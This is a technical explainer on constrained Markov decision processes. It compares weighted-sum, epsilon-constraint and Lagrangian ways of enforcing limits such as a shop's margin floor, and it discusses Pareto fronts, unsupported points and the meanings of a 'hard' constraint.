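# Constrained Markov decision processes: epsilon-constraint, Lagrangian and weighted-sum methods for enforcing hard limits

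## Markov decision processes, constraints and a retail example with a margin floor

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that acts step by step, collects several kinds of reward, and must maximise one of them while keeping the others within stated limits. Engineers use it when a single score doesn't describe what they want well. An online shop, for instance, may want its search results to sell as much as possible while keeping its profit margin above a set minimum. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, CMDPs are the usual starting point for work on safety. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mention applications in robotics, driving, healthcare, and the fine-tuning of language models to give helpful answers while limiting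 harmful ones.

There are three common ways to handle the limit. The weighted-sum method gives each reward a fixed weight and maximises the sum. The epsilon-constraint method imposes the limit directly and searches only among policies that satisfy it. The Lagrangian method penalises any shortfall and adjusts the size of the penalty. These methods can return different policies for the same problem, and whether they do depends a good deal on which policies the agent may use.

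### States, policies and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. In a shop that learns to rank its search results, the state might hold the shopper's query and clicks so far. The action would be the order of the products on the page, and the reward would be what the shopper spends before the next page loads.

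A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy draws the action at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Under a mixed policy, the agent draws one policy at random at the start of an episode (one run of the process, here one shopping session) and follows it to the end.

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 three successive rewards of 10 are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. Shoppers are unpredictable and the policy may be too, so the same policy produces different returns on different days. Most methods therefore optimise the expected return:

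V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over all randomness in the process. Some authors sum over infinitely many steps, while Wachi and colleagues sum over an episode of fixed length.

A Markov decision process can have more than one reward. Suppose each step yields a list of rewards r₀, r₁, …, rₙ, such as revenue and margin. Each reward rᵢ has its own expected return Vᵢ(π), so a policy π has a vector of returns instead of a single number.

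The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives about the smallest example of conflicting rewards. There are two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay, with a reward of 0, or move right. In the right state it can only stay, with a reward of 1 per step under both r₀ and r₁. Moving from left to right gives +1 under r₀ and −1 under r₁. An agent that starts on the left and maximizes only r₀ should move at once, whatever the discount factor γ. Under r₁, moving at once gives a total discounted reward of −1 + γ/(1 − γ), which is −1 when γ = 0 and reaches zero at γ = 0.5.

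### Adding the constraints

The CMDP singles out one reward to maximise and sets a threshold θᵢ for each of the others:

maximise V₀(π) over π, subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n

This threshold is a floor, the lowest acceptable value of that return. A policy that meets every floor is feasible, and solving the CMDP means finding the best feasible policy. The post's formulation considers all policies, including those that randomise or remember the whole history. With a floor of zero on the return from r₁ in the two-state example, moving right immediately is infeasible for an agent with γ = 0 but feasible for one with γ = 0.5. Changing the discount factor therefore changes the constraint, even if the floor stays the same.

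Much of the safety literature instead writes the limit as a cost that must stay within a budget. Wachi and colleagues, for example, give each step a cost between 0 and 1 and put a ceiling on the expected discounted sum. A ceiling on cost is equivalent to a floor on reward, because a cost is a negative reward. Keeping a quantity within a range takes two constraints, a floor and a ceiling. Prytula does this for the exposure of a store's own brands in *Multi-Objective RL and Fairness at Scale*, a textbook chapter built around a simulated pet-supplies shop. The chapter also sets a floor on margin and limits how much the rankings may fluctuate.

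The standard monograph is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its typical controller has to keep delays and losses low while keeping throughput high. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) had already shown how to treat problems that maximise one discounted reward under inequality constraints on others.

### Achievable returns and the Pareto front

Each policy corresponds to one point, its vector of expected returns. The achievable set contains every point that an allowed policy attains. With the same products and shoppers, a shop that deploys only deterministic policies has fewer points to choose from than one that is willing to randomise.

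One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every return and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no allowed policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of return vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies. In *A Homotopy Continuation Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization*, Ogunleye, Yao and colleagues (2026) equivalently describe a Pareto-optimal point as one from which no objective can improve unless another gets worse.

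A Pareto-optimal policy can be infeasible because its margin is far below the floor. Feasibility doesn't guarantee Pareto-optimality either, since a policy well above the floor can still earn less revenue than is possible at the same margin.

### The shop

Suppose the shop's ranking agent has three deterministic policies. Policy A might promote discounted bestsellers, policy C might promote the store's own brands, and policy B might fall between them. Revenue is the return to maximise, V₀, and margin, V₁, must stay at or above a floor θ₁ of 18 per session.

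| Policy | Revenue per session | Margin per session | Margin relative to the floor of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 8 below |
| B | 75 | 20 | 2 above |
| C | 60 | 30 | 12 above |

Every session under a policy yields exactly the figures listed for that policy. Real sessions vary, and many end without a purchase, but the simplification is useful because each session then matches its policy's average. Margins can therefore differ between sessions only if the shop switches among the three policies.

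All three policies are Pareto-optimal among themselves, because switching from one to another always improves either margin or revenue and worsens the other. Going from A to B gains 10 of margin and loses 25 of revenue, and going from B to C gains another 10 of margin and loses 15 of revenue. B would dominate a fourth policy with revenue 70 and margin 15, because B has higher revenue and higher margin.

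The floor rules out A. If the shop has to use the same one of the three in every session, the best choice is B, which earns 15 more than C. A floor of 35 would rule out all three, and the problem would have no solution.

### Three formulations

Weighted-sum scalarization replaces the several rewards by one. The designer picks non-negative weights wᵢ, which usually add up to 1, and solves

maximise Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ(π) over π

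For the shop, this means choosing a weight w and maximising w × revenue + (1 − w) × margin. The formula doesn't include the margin floor of 18, so the floor can affect the result only through the choice of w. Some Pareto-optimal points, called unsupported points, may not maximise any weighted sum.

The epsilon-constraint method keeps one objective and turns each of the others into a requirement:

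maximise V₀(π) over π, subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ εᵢ for i = 1, …, n

*Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) states the epsilon-constraint problem in this form, with lower bounds. Miettinen minimises throughout and so uses upper bounds, and credits the method to Haimes, Lasdon and Wismer's *On a Bicriterion Formulation of the Problems of Integrated System Identification* (1971). Prytula points out that setting εᵢ = θᵢ gives exactly the CMDP. The two differ mostly in how they are used. Someone exploring trade-offs solves the problem repeatedly with different values of ε to trace the Pareto front, whereas the shop has one floor, presumably set by its finance department, and solves the problem once.

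Lagrangian relaxation takes the constraint out of the list of requirements and puts it into the objective. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, which multiplies the slack, the amount by which the return exceeds its floor:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of [ V₀(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − θᵢ) ]

Prytula, in *Convex Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, writes out the Lagrangian for a ranking problem with a margin floor. In the running example it is revenue + λ × (margin − 18). The slack, margin − 18, is negative when a policy falls short of the floor, so a multiplier of λ = 1 turns A's shortfall of 8 into a penalty of 8 and C's surplus of 12 into a bonus of 12. The inner maximisation finds the best policy for a given λ, and its value is an upper bound on the revenue of any feasible policy. The outer minimisation finds the λ that makes this bound as tight as possible.

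### Two meanings of "hard"

People who ask for a hard limit can mean either of two things, and a policy may satisfy one while badly failing the other.

In the first sense, a limit is hard if the problem statement allows no gain elsewhere to make up for violating it. The CMDP's floors are hard in this way. Policy A would be infeasible even if it earned 10,000 per session, because feasibility does not depend on revenue. In a weighted sum, enough revenue will outweigh any shortfall in margin, as long as revenue has some weight.

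In the second sense, a limit is hard if no single episode, or no single step, may break it. A CMDP doesn't guarantee this, because its constraint applies to an expected value. Suppose the shop tosses a fair coin before each session and follows A on heads and C on tails. The expected margin is 20, so the floor of 18 holds, but half of all sessions bring in only 10. That is probably acceptable for a shop, since its profit accumulates over thousands of sessions. A robot that works beside people, however, can't make up for a collision by operating safely the rest of the time.

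Wachi and colleagues compare versions of the constraint, each written as a limit on cost. One bounds the expected total cost. A stricter one requires the total cost of an episode to stay within the budget with probability 1. Another applies the probability-1 requirement to the cost of each step. They connect this per-step limit with safe exploration, where the agent has to respect the limit even while it is learning.

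Safety researchers tend to use "hard" only in the second sense, so they would call an ordinary CMDP constraint "soft". Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, call the expected-cost limit soft because individual trajectories can violate the safety condition even under an optimal policy. Their hard version requires the condition to hold at every step. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive budget on expected cost suits things like battery use or wear and tear, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so they set the budget for it to zero.

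The two senses coincide when the budget is zero and costs can never be negative, because an expected sum of zero then means that the cost is zero in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. This also explains the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where a constraint is hard if its threshold equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, and soft if the threshold is higher. The shop could apply this by defining each session's cost as its shortfall below 18 and requiring an expected shortfall of zero. The coin toss between A and C then violates the constraint, with an expected shortfall of 4, because C's surplus no longer offsets A's deficit.

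Practitioners also distinguish between what training optimises and what a live system permits. Prytula's chapter calls the CMDP's limits soft constraints and keeps the word "guardrails" for monitoring, fallbacks and filters that act while the system is ranking for real customers. They are needed because a trained policy can still break its limits in use, for instance when shoppers behave differently from those in the training data. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly places Lagrangian methods at the soft end of a continuum and strict filters on the agent's actions at the hard end, and advises combining soft methods in training with hard filters at execution. An optimisation theorist could therefore call a margin floor hard while a safety engineer calls the same floor soft, and both would be right by the conventions of their fields.

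Two narrower terms avoid the ambiguity. An expectation constraint is a limit on the average over episodes, so individual episodes may violate it. A hard guardrail is a limit that must hold in every episode or at every step, and designers usually enforce it by restricting what the agent can do. The shop's floor of 18 is an expectation constraint.

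## Weighted sums of rewards and the trade-offs they miss

The simplest way to get more margin out of the shop's ranking agent is to reward it for margin. The designer picks a weight w and merges the two rewards of each step into one:

r = r₀ + w·r₁

Revenue keeps a weight of 1 because only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best. For example, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 rank policies the same way as weights of 1 and 2. The expected return under the merged reward is V₀(π) + w·V₁(π), since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The problem is now an ordinary MDP with a single reward, so the shop can run any standard learning algorithm on it.

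That convenience explains much of the method's popularity. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes weighted sums as common practice for problems such as those at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, which has to assign orders to couriers and price the offers it makes them. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against fixed weights for strict requirements in deep learning, but acknowledges three advantages: standard training code can minimise the single objective as it stands, the problem only has to be differentiable, and a training step takes about as much computation as it would without the extra term.

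If both weights are strictly positive, a policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. Suppose π maximises V₀ + w·V₁ for some w > 0, and another allowed policy π′ dominates π. Then π′ is at least as good on both returns and strictly better on one. Because both weights are positive, π′ has a strictly higher weighted sum, which contradicts the choice of π. The argument works for any number of objectives and any class of policies.

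If one reward has a weight of zero, maximizing the weighted sum can select an action that is worse on that reward and no better on the others. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a single step and five actions. Two of the actions score 0.8 on the first reward, but one scores 0.7 on the second reward and the other scores 0.2. Training on the first reward alone leaves them tied, so the agent may choose the action that scores 0.2. That action is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative improves every reward at once.

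### The supporting line

Put margin on the horizontal axis and revenue on the vertical axis, and mark A, B and C as points. All points with the same weighted score s lie on the line

revenue = s − w × margin

which falls by w for every extra unit of margin. Raising s moves the line upwards without tilting it. To maximise the score, slide the line up for as long as it still touches the achievable set. The last point it touches is the maximiser, and if it touches several at once, they tie. In this final position it is a supporting line of the set. Its normal, the direction perpendicular to it, is (w, 1), which is simply the list of weights. Choosing weights therefore means choosing a direction, and the method returns the achievable point that lies furthest in that direction. With three objectives the line becomes a plane, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

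The slope gives w a plain reading as an exchange rate. At w = 2, the shop would give up 2 of revenue to gain 1 of margin. The scores of the three policies are 100 + 10w for A, 75 + 20w for B and 60 + 30w for C:

| w | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 60 | A |
| 1 | 110 | 95 | 90 | A |
| 1.5 | 115 | 105 | 105 | A |
| 2 | 120 | 115 | 120 | A and C |
| 2.5 | 125 | 125 | 135 | C |
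| 3 | 130 | 135 | 150 | C |

A scores highest for every w below 2, and C scores highest for every w above 2. At w = 2, A and C tie at 120, while B scores 115. B does not come first at any weight, although neither A nor C dominates it.

Moving from A to B gives up 2.5 of revenue for each unit of margin gained, but moving from B to C gives up only 1.5. A shop that values margin enough to leave A for B will therefore go on to C. B beats A only if w is above 2.5 and beats C only if w is below 1.5, so no value of w puts B first.

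In the picture, the straight line from A to C passes through a revenue of 80 at a margin of 20, and B lies 5 below it. Every line through B, whatever its slope, has A or C above it. If B earned 85 instead of 75, it would lie above the line from A to C and score highest for every w between 1.5 and 2.5.

B is the best single policy that meets the floor of 18, but a weighted sum can only give the shop A or C. Tuning w more finely doesn't help, because the result jumps from A to C as w passes 2, which raises margin by 20 and lowers revenue by 40.

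### Supported and unsupported points

A Pareto-optimal point is supported if it maximises some non-negative weighted sum of the objectives, and unsupported if it maximises none. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) assigns to each point the set of weights for which it is optimal. This set runs from 0 to 2 for A, runs from 2 upwards for C, and is empty for B, so A and C are supported and B is unsupported.

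Bachtler warns that the literature defines these terms in several conflicting ways, so readers should check which definition a source uses. For example, *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) counts a point as supported only if strictly positive weights can produce it. The same paper notes that in combinatorial problems, where a solution is a selection or arrangement of discrete items, the number of unsupported points may grow exponentially with problem size. A deterministic policy is also a discrete choice, one action for each state, so the shop shouldn't assume that cases like B are rare.

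On a continuous front, the method can miss a whole stretch. According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), tilting the line brings it into contact with every point in turn if the front bulges outwards, but if the front curves inwards, the line touches only the two ends. The textbook therefore calls the method problematic when nobody knows the shape of the front in advance. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms and Differential Game Representations for Exploring Nonconvex Pareto Fronts*, state more generally that weighted sums recover only the convex envelope, which is roughly the shape of a string pulled tight around the outside of the front. The method misses any part of the front that dips behind this envelope.

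The trouble comes from adding the objectives, and other ways of combining them into one number can avoid it. Qiu and colleagues favour Tchebycheff scalarization, which measures how far each return falls short of its best achievable value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest result. In the shop, the best achievable revenue is 100 and the best margin is 30. With a weight of 1 on revenue and 2 on margin, the largest weighted shortfall is 40 for A (20 of margin, doubled), 40 for C (40 of revenue) and only 25 for B. So B comes first. (Qiu and colleagues also add a tiny constant to each shortfall, which changes nothing here.)

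In practice, however, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *GraphAllocBench* that an agent trained with a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff formula to allocate a simulated city's resources still approximated non-convex, broken-up fronts poorly. Like ordinary weights, Tchebycheff weights also don't specify a margin of 18.

### The converse for convex sets

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. When the achievable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal point maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights, so there are no unsupported points.

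The proof separates two convex sets. Let p be a Pareto-optimal point of a convex achievable set S, and let Q be the set of all points strictly better than p on every objective. Q is also convex, and it shares no point with S, because any such point would dominate p. By a standard theorem, a line (or a hyperplane in higher dimensions) separates any two disjoint convex sets, so there are weights, not all zero, under which every point of Q scores at least as high as every point of S. None of these weights is negative, because Q contains points with arbitrarily large values on any one objective, and a negative weight would push their scores below those of S. Q also contains points arbitrarily close to p, so p itself scores at least as high as every point of S.

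With just A, B and C, the proof fails at the separation step. The segment from A to C passes through the region of points that are better than B on both returns, so no line can separate A and C from that region.

The theorem guarantees non-negative weights, and sometimes one of them has to be zero. For example, if the front is a quarter circle with revenue highest at the top end, the curve is level there. The only supporting line at that point is horizontal, which corresponds to a weight of zero on margin. Any positive weight on margin, however small, selects a point further along the arc. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies such cases in welfare economics, where the objectives are the utilities of different people.

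Che and colleagues show that a point of a closed convex set is Pareto-optimal exactly when some sequence of weighted-sum maximisations selects it, with each round choosing among the points that tied in the previous one. Some weights may be zero in the earlier rounds, but all must be positive in the last. They also show that a single round with strictly positive weights is enough in certain problems with straight-edged sets. Qiu and colleagues prove a matching result for MDPs with finitely many states and actions: strictly positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if the agent may randomise, but can miss some if its policy must be deterministic.

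### Flat faces

Many points can share the maximum of a weighted sum. If B's revenue rises from 75 to exactly 80, B lies on the line between A and C. All three policies then score 120 at w = 2, and at every other weight either A or C scores higher than B. B is now a supported point, but no weight reliably selects it. A training run at w = 2 can return any of the three policies, depending on chance factors such as the random starting point, and a run at w = 2.001 should return C. Bachtler proves the general result that a point in the interior of a flat face is optimal only at weights for which all the corners of that face tie.

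Qiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can randomise between two actions. One action gives 0.2 on the first reward and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives 0.8 and 0.2. The two expected rewards add up to 1 for any mixture of the actions. Equal weights therefore score all mixtures the same, while unequal weights favour choosing one action every time, so no choice of weights reliably produces an even balance between the rewards.

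Trying more weights doesn't solve this. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) analyses a test problem whose front consists of k + 1 points on a straight line. If each weight yields one solution, even infinitely many weights find at most three of these points, which are the two ends and whichever point the solver returns when all the points tie. For k = 100, at least 98 of the 101 points remain undiscovered.

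Flat faces are also usual for agents that randomise. Qiu and colleagues prove that, again with finitely many states and actions, such an agent's achievable set is a convex polytope, a shape with corners and flat sides. Weighted sums pick out the corners well but give almost no control over the points between them. The converse theorem still holds for these points, but it gives little help to someone who needs a particular one.

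### What a weight leaves unspecified

Even when some weight leads to the right policy, somebody has to find it, and a weight is hard to judge from its value alone. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a coefficient has no meaning on its own, because it only sets the importance of one quantity relative to others that may have different units. If the shop starts recording margin in cents but leaves revenue in dollars, a weight of 2 on margin has to become 0.02 to express the same preference. A margin floor of 18 dollars becomes 1,800 cents, which anyone in the finance department can check.

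Ceyhan reports that people at delivery companies find weights hard to interpret for similar reasons, and that tuning them can take many computationally intensive runs without producing what the decision-maker wanted. *ParetoChat*, which is meant to address these problems, uses a language model to translate users' plain-language requests into weights or other parameters, then shows them the resulting solution and prompts them for feedback. In tests on past courier assignments, it sometimes mistranslated a preference, so Ceyhan recommends letting users see and correct the parameters.

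A weight also sets the rate at which revenue trades against margin, but it doesn't set a minimum margin. Suppose the shop has settled on w = 3, which selects C and a margin of 30. In December, revenue doubles under every policy and margins stay the same. The scores at w = 3 are now 230 for A, 210 for B and 210 for C, so retraining with the same weight produces A, with a margin of 10, even though the shop's priorities haven't changed. A margin floor of 18 would have ruled out A in both months.

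Ramirez and colleagues distinguish a badly chosen weight, which means solving the wrong problem, from a badly chosen learning rate, which means solving the right problem poorly. Practitioners usually look for an acceptable weight by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. Jiang and colleagues note that a fixed weighting ties the learned policy to one preference, and they study agents that take the weights as an input, so that a user can change them without retraining. Each trial then requires less computation, but the user still has to work out which weight corresponds to a margin of 18.

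Training with evenly spaced weights to see the whole range of trade-offs tends to produce points that are unevenly spaced along the front, even when the front is convex and every point on it is reachable. Das and Dennis explain why in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (1997). The weight sets the slope of the supporting line, and equal changes in weight needn't move the point where that line touches the front by equal distances.

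A made-up example shows how uneven the picture can get. Let a second shop choose any margin m from 0 to 10, with a revenue of 100 − m², and let it give margin a weight u and revenue a weight 1 − u. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives the best margin:

m = u / (2(1 − u))

Nine evenly spaced weights produce these margins:

| u | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
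|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 4.50 |

Eight of the nine runs fall in the lowest fifth of the range, and none reaches the upper half. To explore margins between 5 and 10, the shop would need weights between about 0.91 and 0.95, which it could hardly know beforehand.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of methods for designing the layout of material in a structure, found that evenly spaced weights produced designs that were clustered in one part of the Pareto front and sparse in another. The study attributes this at least partly to the link between weight and slope. Where the front bends sharply, its slope changes a lot over a short distance, so many different weights lead to nearly the same point.

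The remaining objection is that weights make it harder to hold anyone accountable for relaxing a requirement. If an engineer lowers w from 2.2 to 1.9 to improve sales, the shop's policy switches from C to A and its margin falls from 30 to 10, but the change looks like routine tuning in the project's records. Lowering the floor from 18 to 10 would have the same effect on margin, but everyone could see that the shop had relaxed a requirement. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. Training with a fixed penalty may result in a model that gives slightly more helpful answers but also a few unsafe ones, without anyone having openly agreed to that trade-off.

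This objection depends partly on how a team works. A team that trains with weights can still write the floor of 18 into its release checklist and test every new policy against it, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that people can measure the level a policy reaches. The team would then catch A, but it would approve C without any sign that B exists. The checklist therefore solves the accountability problem but doesn't reveal the missing trade-off.

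### Preferences without a threshold

All these criticisms depend on there being a level to meet, and often there isn't one. Ramirez and colleagues themselves consider penalties more natural for soft preferences, for regularisers (terms that discourage unnecessary complexity in models) and for rough proxy measures with no clear threshold. In such cases, a constraint would draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than anyone believes in. They also concede that a fixed weight often gives serviceable results after moderate tuning, but they don't consider this a reason to use one for a strict requirement.

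The weighted sum can also be the right method for the shop. If the owners value a unit of margin at 3 units of revenue, at every level of margin, then C is the best policy and they have no reason to want B. B is an unsupported point, which nobody with a constant exchange rate would choose. Missing it is a defect only if the owners' exchange rate is not constant, for example if they care a lot about margin below 18 and little about it above.

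A floor can also produce odd choices. Suppose a fourth policy has a margin of 17.9 and a revenue of 1,000. A floor of 18 excludes it and leaves the shop with B and a revenue of 75, a result few owners would want. A weighted sum picks the new policy at any plausible weight. Among the original three policies, a floor of 35 leaves the constrained problem without a solution, but a weighted sum with w above 2 still returns C, which comes closest to meeting the floor.

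The choice therefore depends on where the number came from. If 18 is somebody's guess at a sensible balance, the owners may do better to agree on how much revenue a unit of margin is worth and use that as the weight. If it comes from a loan agreement that lets the bank demand repayment when the average margin falls below 18, no exchange rate describes the situation, and the designer needs a method that takes the floor as an input.

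## The epsilon-constraint method

The epsilon-constraint method takes a floor εᵢ for each return Vᵢ other than V₀, and maximises V₀ among the policies π whose other returns are at least their floors. The method also applies when π is a bridge design or a plan for a power grid, as long as someone can work out its values V₀ to Vₙ. When π is a policy and the values are expected returns, the problem is a CMDP, so whatever holds for the method in general also holds for CMDPs, whether or not the agent may randomise.

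### Three guarantees

In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization via Adaptive ε-Constraints Decomposition*, Yang, Katt and Kaski (2026) rely on three long-established results about the method, each of which has a short proof.

Any solution is at least weakly Pareto-optimal. Suppose π solves the problem and some allowed policy π′ is strictly better on every return. Then π′ meets every floor, because π does and π′ has higher returns. But π′ also has a higher V₀, so π can't have been a solution.

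A solution π is Pareto-optimal if it is unique, meaning that no other return vector reaches the same V₀ while meeting the floors. Suppose some policy π′ dominates π. Then π′ also meets the floors and its V₀ is at least as high, so π′ is also a solution. But its returns differ from those of π, which contradicts uniqueness.

Every Pareto-optimal policy π solves the problem for some choice of thresholds, namely εᵢ = Vᵢ(π) for each i. If π did not solve the problem with these thresholds, some policy π′ would have a higher V₀ and be at least as good on every other return. Then π′ would dominate π, which is impossible because π is Pareto-optimal.

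These proofs compare returns one at a time and never add them up, so the shape of the achievable set doesn't matter, whereas the matching theorem for weighted sums requires the set to be convex.

The same reasoning gives a test for Pareto-optimality. We maximise each return in turn, with the thresholds on the other returns set at the policy's own values. The policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when none of these maxima is higher than the policy's own value for that return. B passes because the most revenue the shop can get with a margin of at least 20 is 75, and the most margin it can get with revenue of at least 75 is 20.

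### The shop at every floor

With three deterministic policies, the shop can solve its problem by inspection:

| Margin floor | Policies that meet it | Result | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or lower | A, B, C | A | 100 |
| above 10, up to 20 | B, C | B | 75 |
| above 20, up to 30 | C | C | 60 |
| above 30 | none | no solution | none |

With a floor of 18, the epsilon-constraint method selects B, which a weighted sum cannot select at any weight. On the plot with margin on the horizontal axis, the floor is a vertical line. The method discards every point to the left of it and selects the highest remaining point. B's position below the line from A to C no longer matters, because the floor excludes A and B earns more than C.

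The answer also remains B when revenue doubles in December, a change that switched the choice under a weight of 3 from C to A. The method also handles flat faces. If B's revenue were exactly 80, a floor of 18 would still return B every time.

In the table, a floor of 18 costs the shop 25 of revenue compared with no floor. Raising the floor from 18 to 20 costs nothing more, but raising it slightly above 20 costs another 15. These comparisons help anyone who isn't sure where to set the floor. For instance, trying a floor of 17 would reveal the hypothetical policy with a margin of 17.9 and a revenue of 1,000.

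### Tracing a whole front

To trace the front, a designer solves the problem again and again with different thresholds. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, do this for a simulated self-driving car that has to find a compromise when no plan satisfies all its safety rules. Each objective is the estimated risk of a collision with one other road user. The procedure has four steps:

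1. Estimate the range of each objective.
2. Divide each range into d equal intervals, which gives d thresholds per objective.
3. Solve the problem for every combination of thresholds, skipping those that no solution can meet.
4. Discard every result that another result dominates.

One way to get the ranges is to build a payoff table, which lists the values of all the objectives when each is optimised alone. *epscm.gms*, an example model from the optimisation software maker GAMS, builds such a table for a power system that must balance cost, carbon emissions and dependence on oil and gas. In the shop, maximising revenue alone gives A and maximising margin alone gives C, so the floors worth trying run from 10 to 30. With d = 5, floors of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 return A, B, B, C and C, so solving five problems yields three distinct policies. A grid with only 10 and 30 would have missed B.

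A more efficient method for two objectives is to solve the first problem with no floor, then set each new floor just above the margin of the last result. This gives A, then B, then C. The fourth problem is infeasible, so the list is complete.

The grid's main drawback is its size. With l objectives and d thresholds for each, optimising one objective and constraining the rest gives d^(l−1) combinations of thresholds. Wu and Lyu optimise each objective in turn, so they solve l × d^(l−1) problems. With three other road users, grids of d = 2, 3 and 5 meant 12, 27 and 75 problems, which took 6.8, 16.3 and 44.8 seconds on average. The simulation's time step is 0.1 seconds, so Wu and Lyu had to compute the plans in advance. At the same speed, nine objectives with d = 5 would mean about 3.5 million problems and 24 days of computing. In reinforcement learning, each problem is a training run, which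 usually takes far longer than half a second.

Much of this work is wasted. The designer may set floors that cannot all be met at once, even if each is achievable alone, and often finds this out only by trying. Wu and Lyu also found that different combinations of thresholds often produced repeated or dominated results.

In return, the points tend to be more evenly spread than those from a range of weights. Ogunleye and colleagues ran both methods on a test problem with two objectives and measured the distances between neighbouring points on the front. The standard deviation of these distances was 2.6 times their mean for the weighted sum and 0.34 times for the epsilon-constraint method. The largest gap with the epsilon-constraint method was less than a quarter as wide as with the weighted sum. The sweep produced 199 feasible solutions, of which 150 were non-dominated.

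If the agent can randomise, a grid may not be necessary. Li, Ju and Shroff (2025), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, start from one optimal deterministic policy and move to neighbours that differ from it in a single state. In almost all finite MDPs, this recovers the exact front after solving only one single-objective problem. But the algorithm requires all the transition probabilities, which a learning agent normally doesn't know.

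### Ties and the reward for slack

Even a perfect solver can return a policy that is only weakly Pareto-optimal. Suppose the shop adds a policy D with a revenue of 75 and a margin of 19. B dominates D, but both earn 75 and both are feasible at a floor of 18, so the solver could return either one.

Mavrotas (2009), in *Effective implementation of the ε-constraint method in Multi-Objective Mathematical Programming problems*, repairs this by adding a small reward for slack:

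maximise V₀(π) + δ Σᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − εᵢ), subject to the same thresholds

With δ = 0.001, B scores 75.002 and D scores 75.001, so the method selects B. In general, if π′ dominates π, then π′ meets the same floors and scores strictly higher for any positive δ, so a dominated policy can never be the solution. This holds whether or not the solution is unique.

The reward for slack, δ, has to stay small because it makes the objective a weighted sum. At a floor of 18, B scores 75 + 2δ and C scores 60 + 12δ. Once δ exceeds 1.5, C scores higher, and the method again misses B at every floor. Yang and colleagues use a value of about 0.001. How small δ must be depends on the units, so it makes sense to divide each slack by the range of its objective first.

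In *An improved version of the augmented ε-constraint method (AUGMECON2)*, Mavrotas and Florios (2013) later refined the technique to find the complete Pareto set in integer problems, where the choices are whole numbers.

### Filling gaps with constrained training

C-MORL, an algorithm for multi-objective reinforcement learning, avoids the grid by using constraints only where the Pareto front has gaps. In *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) begin with weighted sums, training a handful of policies in parallel, each with its own fixed weights. They also keep intermediate versions of the policies from training. This gives a rough front with gaps.

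The algorithm then picks the policies in the sparsest regions of the front. For each policy, it takes the distance between its two neighbours in each return, divides it by the range of that return and adds up the results. A higher total means a sparser region.

From each selected policy, C-MORL takes a series of constrained training steps. Each step maximises one return while keeping every other return at or above a fraction β (typically 0.9) of its latest value. The algorithm does this for each return in turn, so the policies spread out in several directions. Because these floors are reset at each step, a return that loses 10% each time falls to 59% of its starting value after five steps. This suits exploration, but a shop that needs a margin of 18 would have to keep the floor fixed.

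Liu and colleagues enforce the floors by adding a logarithmic term that falls towards minus infinity as a return approaches its floor from above. The number of constrained problems is n × K × N, for n objectives, K steps and N selected policies, so it grows linearly, not exponentially, with the number of objectives. The growth is linear because the method doesn't try to cover the whole front, so with N fixed, it covers a front with more dimensions more thinly.

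Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on ten benchmarks with two to nine objectives, including simulated robots and the heating of large buildings. Their main measure was hypervolume, the volume of return space that the discovered policies dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. C-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on all ten benchmarks. On the nine-objective building task, it scored 7.93 × 10³¹, against 7.28 × 10³¹ for the best competitor. Three of the five competing methods failed to finish that task within 100 hours.

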